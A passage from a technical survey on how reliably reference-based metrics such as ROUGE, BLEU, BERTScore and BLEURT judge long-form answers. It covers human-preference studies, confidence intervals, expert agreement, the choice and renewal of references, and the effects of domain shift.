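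The language matters too. *Revisiting Metric Reliability for Fine-grained Evaluation of Machine Translation and Summarization* (2025) tested COMET, which, like BLEURT, is trained on human ratings, in several Indian languages. Paraphrases had little effect on its scores. Negation had a strong effect in Tamil and Telugu but not in the other languages, so results from an English test may not hold in another language.

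**Blindness to equivalent explanations** concerns the answer as a whole. Two answers can give the same account of why bread goes stale even if one starts with the starch and the other with the hard crust, or one takes a paragraph and the other a page. The scores fall even when every sentence is a fair match for something in the other answer. In *Beyond Fluency*, superficial changes to a report's structure lowered BERTScore by 11.5%, more than paraphrasing did and more than any of the clinical errors lowered the standard metrics. Differences in detail can also lower the scores.

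Ignoring order would not fix this, because changing the order can change the meaning. *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts* (2025) offers pairs for testing both problems. Its "montage-style lies" keep the events of a true account but present them in a way that changes the overall meaning, while its paraphrases restructure the account and keep the meaning. ROUGE-1 gives the same score to a text and any rearrangement of its words, and ROUGE-L can lower the score for a rearrangement whether or not the meaning changes.

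### Do artificial errors resemble real ones?

When a language model gets something wrong today, it is more likely to give a plausible but mistaken mechanism over several sentences, or to leave out an important exception, than to swap two words or repeat a phrase thirty times, which it rarely does. The synthetic errors that He and colleagues used don't cover real ones well, as they concede. There is also evidence that the source of an error matters. Gharsallah and colleagues had people write all the errors in BUMP, a set of 889 summaries with one error each, because, they report, errors made by models were systematically different.

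Better editing partly resolves this objection. Gharsallah and colleagues asked for plausible substitutions, and two evaluators compared the results with errors written by an expert without being told which was which. Neither source came out ahead in 82.5% of 80 pairs. However, the evaluators' agreement was barely above chance (a Cohen's kappa of 0.11, where 1 is perfect), and they did not compare the substitutions with mistakes that models had made on their own.

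A metric that scores the deliberate error "starch does not recrystallise" above a correct paraphrase can't be trusted with subtler errors, even if the example is artificial. Passing the test shows only that the metric can handle that kind of change.

Testers can also collect wrong answers from the systems they want to evaluate and ask an expert to correct each one with as few changes as possible. Each wrong answer and its correction form a test pair with a natural error. This takes more expert time than automatic editing, and it still doesn't show how often each error occurs or how much it matters to readers.

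## Checking metrics against human judgements of long answers

Researchers collect human judgements to find out how often a metric goes wrong on real answers, which tests with edited answers can't show. They usually show people two answers to the same question, ask which is better, and check whether the metric gives that answer the higher score. The main studies of long answers cover ROUGE and BERTScore, and one also covers BLEURT. There is very little on BLEU or on BARTScore with a reference.

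### What ROUGE-L rewards on ELI5

Krishna, Roy and Iyyer (2021), in *Hurdles to Progress in Long-form Question Answering*, built a system that topped the public ELI5 leaderboard, which measured answer quality with ROUGE-L. Each question has 12 human answers on average, and a candidate's score is its highest ROUGE-L against any of them. To test the metric, they also scored two kinds of text that don't answer the question: the question itself repeated five times, and a human answer to a random question from the training set.

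| Text | ROUGE-L (out of 100) |
|---|---|
| RAG, an earlier system | 16.1 |
| Human answer to a random training question | 16.2 |
| BART + DPR, an earlier system | 18.5 |
| The question, repeated five times | 20.0 |
| Longest human answer to the question | 21.2 |
| The leaderboard-topping system | 24.4 |
| Human answer with the highest ROUGE-L | 26.2 |

These scores are for the validation questions. On the test set, the repeated question scored 16.9, just below BART + DPR's 17.4 but above RAG's 14.1. Repeating the question helps because a question is much shorter than a typical reference, so the copies raise recall. Once a text is longer than the reference, the length penalty described earlier outweighs this gain.

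The new system also scored 3.2 ROUGE-L points higher than the longest human answers. When Krishna and colleagues showed people both, 68% of 203 ratings favoured the human answer, 14% the system's, and the rest were ties. ROUGE-L therefore ranked the two sources the wrong way round, even after averaging over 1,507 questions. A higher score can't be read as a sign of near-human quality, though this result doesn't rule out using ROUGE to compare closely related models, which is how the creators of ELI5 defended it.

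The comparison is somewhat unfair to the human answers. Each was scored against one fewer reference, because it couldn't be compared with itself. Reddit users can also read the existing replies before posting, and may deliberately add something different. Such an answer can still be good, as Candidate C is.

A system can also get a high ROUGE-L by repeating answers it memorized in training. At least 81% of the validation questions had a paraphrase in the training set. For each question, the researchers retrieved seven similar training questions and picked whichever of their answers had the highest ROUGE-L. The chosen answers scored 28.5, higher than anything in the table.

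The people who compared the answers were mostly computer science graduate students, and they spent about two minutes on each pair. They said they were often unfamiliar with the topics, which made it hard to judge whether an answer was correct.

### Preferences of experts in seven fields

Xu and colleagues hired 13 experts in biology, physics, chemistry, economics, law, technology and history, each with at least a bachelor's degree in their field. The researchers took 20 recent Reddit questions per field and made 140 pairs of answers. 75 pairs had a highly upvoted human answer and one by GPT-3, and the other 65 had two human answers. The experts explained each of their 260 judgements in writing.

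The researchers also added judgements from Krishna and colleagues and from WebGPT, an OpenAI project that trained a model to search the web and write long answers. This made 3,478 comparisons of overall quality. They scored each answer against the available ELI5 references with ROUGE-L, BERTScore's F1 and BLEURT-20, and kept the best score from each metric. The table gives pairwise accuracies.

| Source of the pairs | Pairs | ROUGE | BERTScore | BLEURT | Choosing the longer answer | Human agreement |
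|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 129 | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.80 |
| WebGPT, human against model | 637 | 0.53 | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.73 |
| WebGPT, model against model | 1,923 | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.73 |
| Krishna and colleagues, human against model | 419 | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.42 | 0.61 | not reported |
| Krishna and colleagues, model against model | 370 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.48 | not reported |

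None of the three metrics exceeded 0.62 on any set, and none was consistently the best. On the human-against-model pairs from Krishna and colleagues, all three did worse than chance. People chose the human answer in 81% of those pairs, but the metrics more often scored the model's answer higher. BERTScore and BLEURT can recognise paraphrases, so they should have done much better than ROUGE if wording were the main problem. A more likely explanation is that the human answers differed from the references in content or length.

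The metrics did no better when people judged factual accuracy alone. On the human-against-model pairs, the metrics' accuracy was 0.46 to 0.52 for WebGPT and 0.33 to 0.40 for Krishna and colleagues. This is a serious weakness because experts mentioned factual accuracy more than any other aspect, in 36 of the 50 expert explanations that Xu and colleagues analysed, compared with 20 of 50 from WebGPT's non-expert raters. BERTScore did better on coherence in one set, with an accuracy of 0.69 on the model-against-model pairs from Krishna and colleagues.

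Xu and colleagues also tested BARTScore, which had an accuracy of 0.60 on the expert pairs and between 0.49 and 0.58 on the others. But they ran it on the question and the answer, without a reference, so these figures don't show how well it works as a reference-based metric. The study has no result for BLEU against references.

### How much 109 pairs can show

The three reference-based metrics had only 109 expert pairs to score, because the 20 history pairs had no other answers to serve as references. With so few pairs, chance has a large effect. For an accuracy $p$ measured on $n$ pairs, an approximate 95% confidence interval is

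$$p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For ROUGE, $p = 0.58$ and $n = 109$. The standard error is 0.047, so the margin is 0.09 and the interval runs from 0.49 to 0.67. That includes 0.50, so the result is compatible with guessing. Here are the intervals for some of the other results.

| Result | Accuracy | Pairs | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERTScore, experts | 0.57 | 109 | 0.48 to 0.66 |
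| BLEURT, experts | 0.62 | 109 | 0.53 to 0.71 |
| Longer answer, experts | 0.68 | 129 | 0.60 to 0.76 |
| ROUGE, WebGPT models | 0.53 | 1,923 | 0.51 to 0.55 |
| BLEURT, human against model (Krishna and colleagues) | 0.42 | 419 | 0.37 to 0.47 |

BLEURT got 68 of the 109 expert pairs right, and ROUGE got 63. BLEURT probably did better than chance, but there is little evidence that it is more accurate than ROUGE.

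The results are clearer on the larger sets. ROUGE was better than chance on WebGPT's model answers, but only slightly, so a statistically significant result can still be useless in practice. BLEURT's failure on the human-against-model pairs is also too large to be due to chance. The formula assumes that the pairs are independent, so the true intervals are somewhat wider when several pairs share a question.

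Anyone planning a similar test can use the formula to choose the number of pairs. Measuring an accuracy of about 0.58 to within 0.03 takes roughly 1,040 pairs. Judging each pair once would cost about $3,400 at the $3.25 per judgement that Xu and colleagues paid.

### The length baseline

Choosing the longer answer matched the experts' preference in 68% of pairs, more often than any of the reference-based metrics. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the length rule was also tested on history pairs and the metrics were not. The human history answers paired with GPT-3's averaged 356 words, far longer than the model's, and experts preferred them about three quarters of the time, so the rule probably did well there.

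The rule, which ignores the content of the answers, was right in 88 of 129 pairs. Even if it got all 20 history pairs right, it was right in 68 of the other 109, as many as BLEURT, the best of the three metrics.

However, judges don't always prefer longer answers. On the other four sets the length rule's accuracy ranged from 0.48 to 0.61, and for coherence in WebGPT's human-against-model pairs it was only 0.38. Whether judges prefer longer answers depends on who the judges are and which systems wrote the answers. A metric's accuracy is therefore hard to interpret without the length rule's accuracy on the same pairs.

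Training on human preferences didn't solve the problem either. Xu and colleagues fine-tuned two language models on thousands of WebGPT comparisons to predict which answer people would choose. On the expert pairs, the models' accuracy was 0.67 and 0.69, about the same as always choosing the longer answer.

### Factoid and non-factoid questions

These pairs came mostly from open-ended questions. Xian and colleagues compared three kinds of question using answers from seven language models. WikiEval has factoid questions based on Wikipedia pages, ASQA has factual questions with more than one interpretation, and ANTIQUE has open-ended, non-factoid questions from Yahoo! Answers. People rated 2,079 answers for correctness and informativeness. The table gives Spearman and then Kendall correlations with these ratings. The LLM judge was a GPT-4 model given either brief or detailed grading instructions.

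| Dataset | Rated answers | ROUGE-L | BERTScore | LLM judge, brief | LLM judge, detailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiEval (factoid) | 350 | 0.56 / 0.43 | 0.56 / 0.43 | 0.51 / 0.44 | 0.49 / 0.43 |
| ASQA (ambiguous) | 343 | 0.11 / 0.08 | 0.16 / 0.12 | 0.42 / 0.32 | 0.55 / 0.45 |
| ANTIQUE (non-factoid) | 1,386 | −0.08 / −0.06 | −0.24 / −0.17 | 0.83 / 0.71 | 0.85 / 0.76 |

On WikiEval, ROUGE-L and BERTScore did about as well as the judge. On ANTIQUE, their correlations were negative, while the judge's were very high. Xian and colleagues attribute the difference to the type of question. A good answer to a factoid question has to share much of the reference's content, but a good answer to an open-ended question may share little of it.

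The study labels these correlations averages, but several fall outside the range of the figures they supposedly average. BERTScore's Spearman correlation on ANTIQUE is −0.24, while its correlations for the seven individual models range from −0.10 to 0.26. The −0.24 evidently comes from pooling all the answers, so it reflects differences between models as well as differences between answers. BERTScore must have tended to give higher scores to models that people rated lower.

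Averaging the seven separate correlations gives 0.02 for BERTScore and 0.06 for ROUGE-L on ANTIQUE. The correlation for the judge with brief instructions falls from 0.83 to 0.61. On WikiEval, both metrics stay at about 0.56. The metrics therefore still track human ratings less closely on ANTIQUE than on WikiEval, but within each model's answers, BERTScore is better described as unrelated to human ratings than as negatively related to them.

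Each separate correlation uses one model's answers to different questions, so it shows whether the metric gives higher scores to that model's better answers. A developer choosing between two answers to the same question needs the pairwise test instead.

The study also has only one dataset for each question type, and WikiEval and ANTIQUE differ in subject matter and the source of their references too. WikiEval has 50 questions, so for a single model, a correlation of 0.56 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.33 to 0.73. The result gives more support for using ROUGE or BERTScore on closed questions than on open ones, but it doesn't establish that question type alone explains the difference.

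### Human judges who see the reference

The experts in the study by Xu and colleagues didn't see the references, so they could reward an answer for a correct point that the reference left out. This puts a reference-based metric at a disadvantage. *LFQA-E* (Fan, Ling and colleagues, 2026) largely removed this problem. Experts checked that every reference covered the key points. Annotators then identified the key information in the reference and chose the answer that contained more of it, or declared a tie. The benchmark has 7,323 comparisons, 6,130 of them in English.

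This is close to what ROUGE and BERTScore are supposed to measure, yet they did poorly. The first column of figures counts ties as a third verdict, and the second leaves out the pairs that people called ties.

| Method (English questions) | Accuracy with ties | Accuracy without ties |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the longer answer | 42.8% | 42.7% |
| BERTScore | 54.1% | 56.0% |
| ROUGE-1 | 55.5% | 57.5% |
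| GPT-4o as judge | 61.7% | 66.3% |
| People with doctorates | 83.3% | not reported |

The benchmark is large enough that ROUGE's 57.5% is unlikely to be due to chance. Even if all the comparisons for one question counted as a single observation, the margin of error would be about three percentage points. ROUGE scores therefore carry a little information about which answer covers more of the reference.

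Choosing the longer answer was right in 42.7% of the English pairs, so choosing the shorter one would have been right in about 57%, almost exactly ROUGE's accuracy. On the Chinese questions, the longer answer was right in 56.9% of pairs without ties, compared with 53.8% for ROUGE and 56.6% for BERTScore. A length rule therefore matched or beat the metrics in both languages, but it had to favour shorter answers in English and longer ones in Chinese.

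The accuracies are low partly because *LFQA-E* deliberately makes most of its comparisons close. It pairs human answers with similar votes or marks and uses two models of similar ability. ROUGE might do better on pairs with an obvious winner. The human result shows that readers can still find differences within these close pairs.

Newer language models narrowed the gap but did not close it. GPT-5 reached 64.8% on the English questions with ties included, and ChatEval, which has several instances of GPT-4o debate the answers, reached 70.7%. The same study ran six LLM judges on the expert data from Xu and colleagues, where they scored between 66% and 74%, with GPT-5 at 69%. In Xu and colleagues' own study, choosing the longer answer scored 68%. Three of the six judges beat that by two points or less, and one scored below it.

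### Expert disagreement as a ceiling

A common reply to such results is that experts disagree with each other, so no metric could match them perfectly. Xu and colleagues measured their experts' agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{a - e}{1 - e}$$

Here $a$ is the observed agreement and $e$ is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa was 0.40 in economics, 0.50 in physics, 0.52 in biology and 0.65 in history. The other three fields had only one expert each. If experts choose each side equally often, $e$ is 0.5, so these values mean the experts agreed on about 70% to 83% of pairs.

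Some of the disagreement reflects different values. Two physicists compared answers about how a loudspeaker plays several frequencies at once. One rejected an analogy with ocean waves because sound waves vibrate in a different direction. The other preferred the answer with that analogy because it was easy to understand, so no single score could match both judgements.

Still, the experts' average agreement of 0.80 isn't a strict ceiling. Two simple cases produce the same figure:

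- Experts all agree on 60% of pairs, and the other 40% are toss-ups. Two experts then agree on 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.80 of pairs. The best possible metric also matches a given expert on 0.80.
- Every pair has a better answer, and each expert independently picks it 88.7% of the time. Two experts agree on 0.887² + 0.113² = 0.80 of pairs. A metric that always picks the better answer matches a given expert on 0.89.

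Mixtures of the two fall in between, so the best achievable accuracy is from 0.80 to 0.89. *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance* (Richie, Grover and Tsui, 2022) demonstrated the second case by simulation. Two simulated annotators made noisy decisions and agreed with each other at a kappa of only 0.16. A simple model trained on 1,000 of their labels reached a kappa of 0.35 with them, because it had learned the pattern behind the noise.

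On long answers too, an LLM judge can agree with experts more often than the experts agree with each other. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (Hwang, Naik and colleagues, 2026) collected agreement figures from benchmarks of research reports written by AI systems. On one, DeepResearch Bench, experts agreed with each other 68.4% of the time and with the LLM judge 71.3% of the time. But disagreement among experts does lower an automatic evaluation's measured agreement with them. In the paper's own study, an automatic evaluation had an answer-level Kendall correlation with experts of 0.25 on all the data and 0.36 where the experts agreed.

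Human disagreement therefore explains why no metric gets close to 1, but not most of the gap. ROUGE's 0.58 covers about a quarter of the distance from chance to the experts' 0.80, and BLEURT's 0.62 covers 40% of it. Even the upper ends of their confidence intervals, 0.67 and 0.71, are well below 0.80. Random disagreement also can't explain the below-chance accuracies of 0.42 to 0.46, because noise in the human choices moves a metric's accuracy towards 0.50, not past it.

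Testing metrics only on pairs where all the experts agree would remove much of this uncertainty. Xu and colleagues tried this on a small scale with a 2022 version of GPT-3. They gave the model two worked examples, and it picked the experts' choice in about 40 of 49 such pairs, so software could detect many of the differences that experts agreed on. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026) recommends analysing the patterns of disagreement and reporting confidence intervals with agreement figures.

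ROUGE did better in *EuroExec* (Arnal, Denfir and colleagues, 2026), a study of business questions. Experts graded answers by six language models, including Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Experts also wrote references for 33 of the questions. With these references, ROUGE had a Kendall correlation of 0.29 with the experts' scores, and BLEU had 0.21. Across the full benchmark, rankings based on two experts' scores had a correlation of only 0.35, so ROUGE seems almost as good as a second expert.

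The two figures come from different sets of questions, and 33 is a small number. The comparison was also easier than the close ones in *LFQA-E* because the models differed widely, with the best solving 57% of the tasks and the worst 18%. The references were also unusually strong. Experts preferred the human answer to every model's answer in 74% of the direct rankings. In the study by Xu and colleagues, by contrast, experts preferred GPT-3's answer to a highly upvoted Reddit reply 62% of the time.

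## Choosing references and the cost of keeping them fixed

ROUGE scores agreed fairly well with experts' judgments in *EuroExec*, where experts had written the references, but poorly on ELI5, where the references are popular Reddit replies. The two tests differed in other ways too, but an evaluator can choose the references.

### One reference among many good answers

BLEU and ROUGE scores depend on which good answer the reference's writer happened to write down. Candidate C, which explains staleness by moisture, is true but scores 0 on both because the reference explains staleness by starch. If the writer had thought of moisture first, Candidate C could have been the reference, and the starch explanation would have scored 0.

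Let $V_q$ be the set of all good answers to a question $q$. There are two natural ways to measure how close a candidate $a$ comes to this set, the average similarity to its members and the similarity to the nearest one:

$$S_{\text{mean}}(a) = \mathbb{E}_{r \in V_q}\big[S(r,a)\big] \qquad\qquad S_{\text{best}}(a) = \max_{r \in V_q} S(r,a)$$

A single reference is one sample from $V_q$. It gives a noisy estimate of the mean score and usually underestimates the best score. Averaging over many questions reduces the noise when comparing systems, but it doesn't remove a bias that all the references share, such as a common style.

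Good answers differ a lot in wording, even in translation. In *Mitrasamgraha*, Nehrdich, Allport and colleagues (2026) scored seven good English translations of the same 100 verses of the Bhagavad-gītā against one another, and BLEU averaged only 25.2 out of 100. For summaries, *References Matter* reports average ROUGE-L scores of 25 to 29 when human summaries of the same text are scored against one another.

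A question can have several reasonable readings, each with a different answer. In *A Living Benchmark for Information Retrieval from Electronic Health Records*, Cahoon, Stanwyck and colleagues (2026) took 100 questions that a doctor might ask about a patient's history. A language model proposed other reasonable readings of each question, such as one limited to a shorter period, and wrote an answer to each. Physicians accepted at least one of these additional readings for 87 of the questions, and for those 87 they accepted about three on average.

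Cahoon and colleagues then rescored answers from nine language models, comparing each answer with whichever accepted reference suited it best. Fact recall, the share of the reference's facts that an LLM judge finds in the answer, rose by 0.12, or 31%. Some of that rise is automatic, because the best of several scores can't be lower than the original one, so the rankings are more informative. The best and worst systems kept their places, but one system moved from 10th to 4th. The judge compared facts instead of words, so even a metric that handled every paraphrase correctly would give scores that depend on the choice of reference.

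### Expert answers scored against expert answers

In *MORQA*, Yim, Ben Abacha and colleagues (2025) tested how well expert answers score with other experts' answers as references. They used patients' questions about wounds, each with photographs and three expert answers. They scored one expert answer against the other two, and GPT-4o's answer against all three.

| English wound-care questions | Held-out expert answer | GPT-4o answer |
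|---|---|---|
| Number of references | 2 | 3 |
| BLEU | 0.047 | 0.062 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.435 | 0.450 |
| BERTScore | 0.663 | 0.664 |
| GPT-4o as judge | 0.552 | 0.615 |
| Human experts | 0.975 | 0.863 |

All four automatic methods scored GPT-4o as high as the experts or higher, while the human judgements favour the experts. Experts found 97.5% of one another's answers acceptable, whereas 0.863 appears to be GPT-4o's average rating on a scale of 0, 0.5 and 1. Because the two figures use different scales, the difference between them does not precisely measure how much better the experts were.

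The extra reference also helps GPT-4o if the metric takes the best score. If an answer's scores against different references are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$, the best of two is on average $0.56\sigma$ above the mean, and the best of three $0.85\sigma$ above it. With a $\sigma$ of 0.05, the third reference adds 0.014, about as much as GPT-4o's whole lead on ROUGE-L. The English results therefore show that the metrics didn't score the experts' answers higher, but not that GPT-4o's answers were closer to the references.

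In the Chinese version, the gap in ROUGE-L was much larger: the experts scored 0.225 and GPT-4o scored 0.496, although GPT-4o's human score was only 0.661. One more reference is unlikely to more than double a score.

A fairer test would score GPT-4o's answer against each pair of references and average the results. A held-out expert answer is still useful, because it shows how high a good answer can be expected to score. An expert gets about 0.44 on ROUGE-L here, so if a system already scores 0.45, a higher score is little evidence of better answers. The shuffled answers that Krishnappa and colleagues recommend give the low end of the scale.

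### Four ways a fixed reference goes wrong

A fixed reference can omit valid content, differ in style from answers in the new setting, become outdated, or be worse than the answer being scored, and each of these problems needs a different remedy.

When a reference **omits content**, true statements in an answer look like errors. In the study by Cahoon and colleagues, only 17% to 63% of the facts in the systems' answers also appeared in the reference. Yet when the researchers checked a sample of answers against the patients' records, 99.2% of the facts were faithful to them. Some of the additional facts were unnecessary because the models tended to be wordy. More references help if they add content and don't just reword the existing one.

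An excellent reference can be less useful if its style doesn't match the text being scored. Zouhar and Bojar (2024), in *Quality and Quantity of Machine Translation References for Automatic Metrics*, compared four sets of Czech references for the same English news. Across six metrics, the average Kendall correlation with human ratings was 0.129 using the lowest-quality set, 0.154 using references from a high-quality translation agency, and 0.147 using references by translation scholars. The scholars' translations were the best and the most expensive.

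Zouhar and Bojar suggest that the scholars' references did slightly worse because they restructured sentences to sound natural in Czech, while the systems stayed closer to the English. The same references might work better for newer systems that write more naturally. For long answers, the remedy is to collect references in the style the system's users need. If they need patient leaflets, using ten Reddit replies as references instead of one doesn't bring the style any closer to that of a leaflet.

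**Outdated references** penalise correct answers. One benchmark from 2023 still gives China as the world's most populous country, so a model that answers India gets no credit. Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *When Benchmarks Age*, examined questions whose answers can change over time in five popular benchmarks of short factual questions. By July 2025, between 24% and 64% of the references for these questions were out of date. Eight language models lost credit for giving the current answer on 8% to 24% of the questions.

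These figures are approximate, since the automatic search for current answers was right only about 90% of the time. A benchmark's age is a poor guide to how outdated it is, because the benchmarks with the highest and lowest shares both date from 2019.

One outdated number in a long reference lowers an up-to-date answer's score very little, just as one wrong word in the answer would. The score drops more if the whole explanation or recommendation has changed.

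*Judging Against the Reference* (2026) found that LLM judges often fail to follow a reference that conflicts with what they learned in training. As a result, a judge could accept a correct answer that an outdated reference contradicts, but it could also mark down an answer that agrees with a reference newer than its training data.

Scoring against **a reference worse than the candidate** penalises improvement. *REBEAL* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2026) examined WMT translation contests in which experts had marked errors in both the human references and the systems' output. In 2022 and 2023, a human reference ranked first in five of six language pairs, but in 2024 none did in any of the three pairs. Depending on the pair and year, 19% to 87% of the reference segments contained at least one error. A system that avoids such an error differs from the reference and can lose points for it. The same problem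 arises with long answers when experts prefer a model's answer to the reference.

Errors in references matter less for ranking systems if they affect all the systems alike. Kim, Park and Kim damaged good references in seven ways and re-ranked nine translation systems. For five of the seven, including typos and reversed negations, at most 2 of the 36 pairs of systems changed order.

Replacing names in the references, which GPT-5.5 did automatically, disrupted BERTScore more than any other damage. Up to seven pairs changed order, and BERTScore rose in 95% of segments. Replacing a name shouldn't normally make an unchanged candidate match the reference better, so GPT-5.5 may have altered the references in other ways. This result needs checking before anyone relies on it.

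### Who should write the references

Revising existing references can be cheaper than commissioning better ones. In Zouhar and Bojar's study, professional translators edited the lowest-quality references, which raised the average correlation by 0.025, to the level of the best unedited set. Editing that best set raised it by only 0.004. For long answers, a specialist could similarly correct and complete an existing answer.

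References shouldn't be made by editing the output of a system that is being evaluated. Many of the lowest-quality references in that study were edited versions of one competing system's output, which gives that system an advantage.

Language models can write many references cheaply, but someone has to check them. *Khmer PFGen-Bench* (Loem, Imajo and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of 50 school-level questions in Khmer with answers of a few sentences. Its scores combine n-gram statistics from the references with keyword rules. In a test with two models, a human reviewer checked a sample of the references that had passed automatic filters. Only 52% of one model's Khmer references and 8% of the other's were valid, compared with 75% and 50% in Japanese. Generating more references adds valid ones, but the share of wrong ones stays the same.

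Models also tend to reuse the same wording. Loem and colleagues measured the variety of the references by the share of short character sequences in other models' answers that also appeared in them. With 40 references per question, this share was 59% when all the references came from one family of models and 74% when they came from eight families.

A model also scores higher against references it wrote itself. Including a model's own references raised its score by up to 0.04 and changed eight places in a ranking of 19 models. References from other models in the same family can also raise its score, so excluding the whole family's references is safest.

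### How many references to collect

Using several references usually improves a metric's agreement with human ratings when the references are better than the systems' output. *QuestEval* (Scialom, Dray and colleagues, 2021) compared metrics on news summaries using 11 references and using one. The figures are Pearson correlations with human ratings, averaged over four aspects of quality.

| Metric | 11 references | 1 reference |
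|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| BLEU | 0.22 | 0.07 |
| BERTScore | 0.23 | 0.12 |

Those summaries came from systems that predate current language models. *References Matter* confirmed the benefit on the same data but found none for summaries by four newer language models. For these, adding references left the correlations unchanged or slightly lower. People generally rated the newer models' summaries above the human references. This test covered only 48 documents, but it suggests that collecting more references doesn't help much once systems write better summaries than the people who write the references.

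Yim and colleagues varied how many references they gave LLM judges. This table shows the average of three correlations (Kendall, Pearson and Spearman) between the judges' scores and expert ratings.

| References | Wound care, GPT-4o | Wound care, Gemini 1.5 Pro | Dermatology, GPT-4o | Dermatology, Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.38 | 0.37 | 0.38 | 0.41 |
| 2 | 0.35 | 0.29 | 0.39 | 0.46 |
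| 1 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.42 | 0.44 |
| 0 | 0.24 | 0.19 | 0.18 | 0.14 |

On wound care, each additional reference improved agreement with the raters. On dermatology, one reference was about as good as three, and Yim and colleagues suggest that the references there varied too much. Removing the only remaining reference reduced agreement in every column, most sharply on dermatology. The raters could see the references too, which may make the references look more useful than they are. Newer judges may know more medicine and depend less on references.

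In translation, Zouhar and Bojar found that most of the benefit of using multiple references came from the first seven. *A Formal Framework for Fluency-based Multi-Reference Evaluation in Grammatical Error Correction* (2025) reports that scores settled after three or four. However, only 75 of its 1,137 sentences had four or more references, so the later references could hardly have changed the overall score.

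None of these studies varied the number of references for answers of several paragraphs, whose content can differ more. An evaluator can test whether there are enough references by ranking the systems with different random sets of them, as *References Matter* does. If the rankings differ, the evaluator needs more references. In that study, ROUGE needed five to ten references to give rankings as stable as BERTScore's with one. A stable ranking can still be wrong. In the Khmer benchmark, 40 references per question were enough to reproduce the full ranking almost exactly, but when two answers came from leading models, the score matched a native speaker's judgment only 60% of the time.

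A fixed budget can pay for more questions or for more references per question. Zouhar and Bojar cite an earlier study of BLEU in which 100 to 200 sentences with six or seven references each were about as useful as 3,000 sentences with one. The smaller set needs at most 1,400 references instead of 3,000. This ratio may not hold for long answers, because a small set of questions may cover too little of the subject.

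### The best score or the mean

Suppose someone adds Candidate C to the references for the bread question. If a system gives the same answer, its best ROUGE-1 score rises from 0 to 1, but its mean score is only 0.5 because the answer shares no words with the starch explanation. Taking the best score makes sense when each reference is a complete answer, since a good answer needn't resemble all of them.

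But adding a reference can't lower the best score, so Candidate A, the false answer, keeps its 0.89. One bad reference can also give a high score to every answer that repeats its mistake, whereas taking the mean dilutes that reference's influence. *References Matter* found that rankings by ROUGE were more stable with the mean than with the best score.

The mean score across references and the best score agree with human judgments similarly well. Using all four sets of translations, Zouhar and Bojar got average correlations of 0.166 with the mean and 0.165 with the best score, and neither method was consistently better in *MORQA*. For open questions with expert-checked references, the best score makes more sense. When it is used, the number of references should be the same for every system, and preferably for every question.

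### When to renew them

References need updating when the facts change, when the systems' answers become better than the references, or when the references have leaked into training data. Recording the date and source of each reference makes outdated ones easier to find. References for questions about prices, laws or medical advice need checking more often than the reference for a question about bread. Periodic blind comparisons with current systems' answers would show whether experts still prefer the references.

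References can be renewed automatically, but experts are still needed. Cahoon and colleagues used a language model to write questions and references from patients' records, and physicians checked the first set. The researchers then generated 1,000 new questions from hospital admissions two years later, without another review. One model's average fact recall was 0.73 on the checked set and 0.70 on the new one, so the new questions were about as hard. That doesn't show that the new references are correct, and the physicians' review had cut the first set from 675 questions to 508.

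Changing the references changes the scores, even if the systems stay the same. An evaluator can rescore saved answers against the new references if the questions are unchanged. If the questions are new as well, at least one older system has to answer them so that a change in the test isn't mistaken for progress.

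## Measuring what domain shift does to a metric

A new domain can make a score less reliable even when the references are good, because the metric itself may suit the new material less well. Jahan and colleagues state as background that all five metrics do poorly in new domains, but they don't test this. Their experiments leave out the five metrics and compare LLM judges, a small fine-tuned language model and a simple statistical model that predicts preferences from nine features of an answer, such as coherence and completeness. Their test sample spans 129 subject areas, so it could show how a method's accuracy varies by subject, but they report accuracy only for the whole sample (between 66% and 70%).

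Translation researchers have tested the idea directly, and their results differ from metric to metric.

### How an unfamiliar domain misleads a metric

BERTScore, BLEURT and BARTScore all depend on how well a language model represents words. BERTScore's problem with antonyms in everyday language is likely to be worse in technical text, where more of the meaning depends on terms that the model represents poorly. "Hypertension" and "hypotension", for example, probably have similar embeddings, although the conditions need different treatment.

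A rating-trained metric has a further problem because it has learned how much each kind of difference should lower a score. In the WMT ratings that Zouhar and colleagues examined, 45% of segments (usually single sentences) had no errors, and 26% of the errors were major. In their biomedical data, 72% of segments had no errors, but 44% of the errors were major and 8% were critical, a category that most WMT annotators didn't have. Segments with errors averaged −7.6 points in the biomedical data and −4.1 in WMT. A metric trained on WMT ratings has therefore learned mostly from small flaws, but must score translations that are usually error-free and sometimes badly wrong. The harm comes from giving one kind of error too much weight relative to another, since predicting every score too high by the same amount would leave the ranking unchanged.

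People's standards can also change between domains, which affects every metric, including BLEU and ROUGE. In *Beyond "To whom it may concern"* (Merx, Vylomova and Cohn, 2026), native speakers of five languages rated translations both for meaning and for how well they suited their audience and purpose. The two ratings usually agreed, but they differed by more than 20 points out of 100 for 12% of all translations and for 21% of those from conversations. One Khmer translation got 100 for meaning but only 50 for suitability because its tone was too harsh. A metric that weighs tone correctly for news can therefore be wrong for chat. Similarly, a lawyer may reject an answer because it omits an exception that most readers wouldn't notice was missing.

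The biomedical scores capture this last problem only partly. Annotators used the "critical" category for mistakes that make a text unusable, including ones that could injure someone. Zouhar and colleagues weighted these the same as major mistakes to keep the scores compatible with earlier data, so their results can't show whether metrics underrate the most dangerous errors.

### Why raw correlations mislead

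The obvious test of domain shift is whether a metric's correlation with human ratings drops in the new domain. But the correlation also depends on how many errors the translations contain, how much the systems differ, and how consistently people rate the translations.

Ties alone can make a large difference. Because 72% of the biomedical translations are free of errors, two picked at random are both error-free, and so tied in the human ratings, about 52% of the time (0.72 × 0.72), compared with about 20% in the WMT data. The simplest form of Kendall correlation divides by the number of all pairs, so even a metric that ordered all the remaining pairs correctly would score at most 0.48 on the biomedical data and 0.80 on WMT. Other forms adjust for ties, but they can't make the two datasets equally hard to rank.

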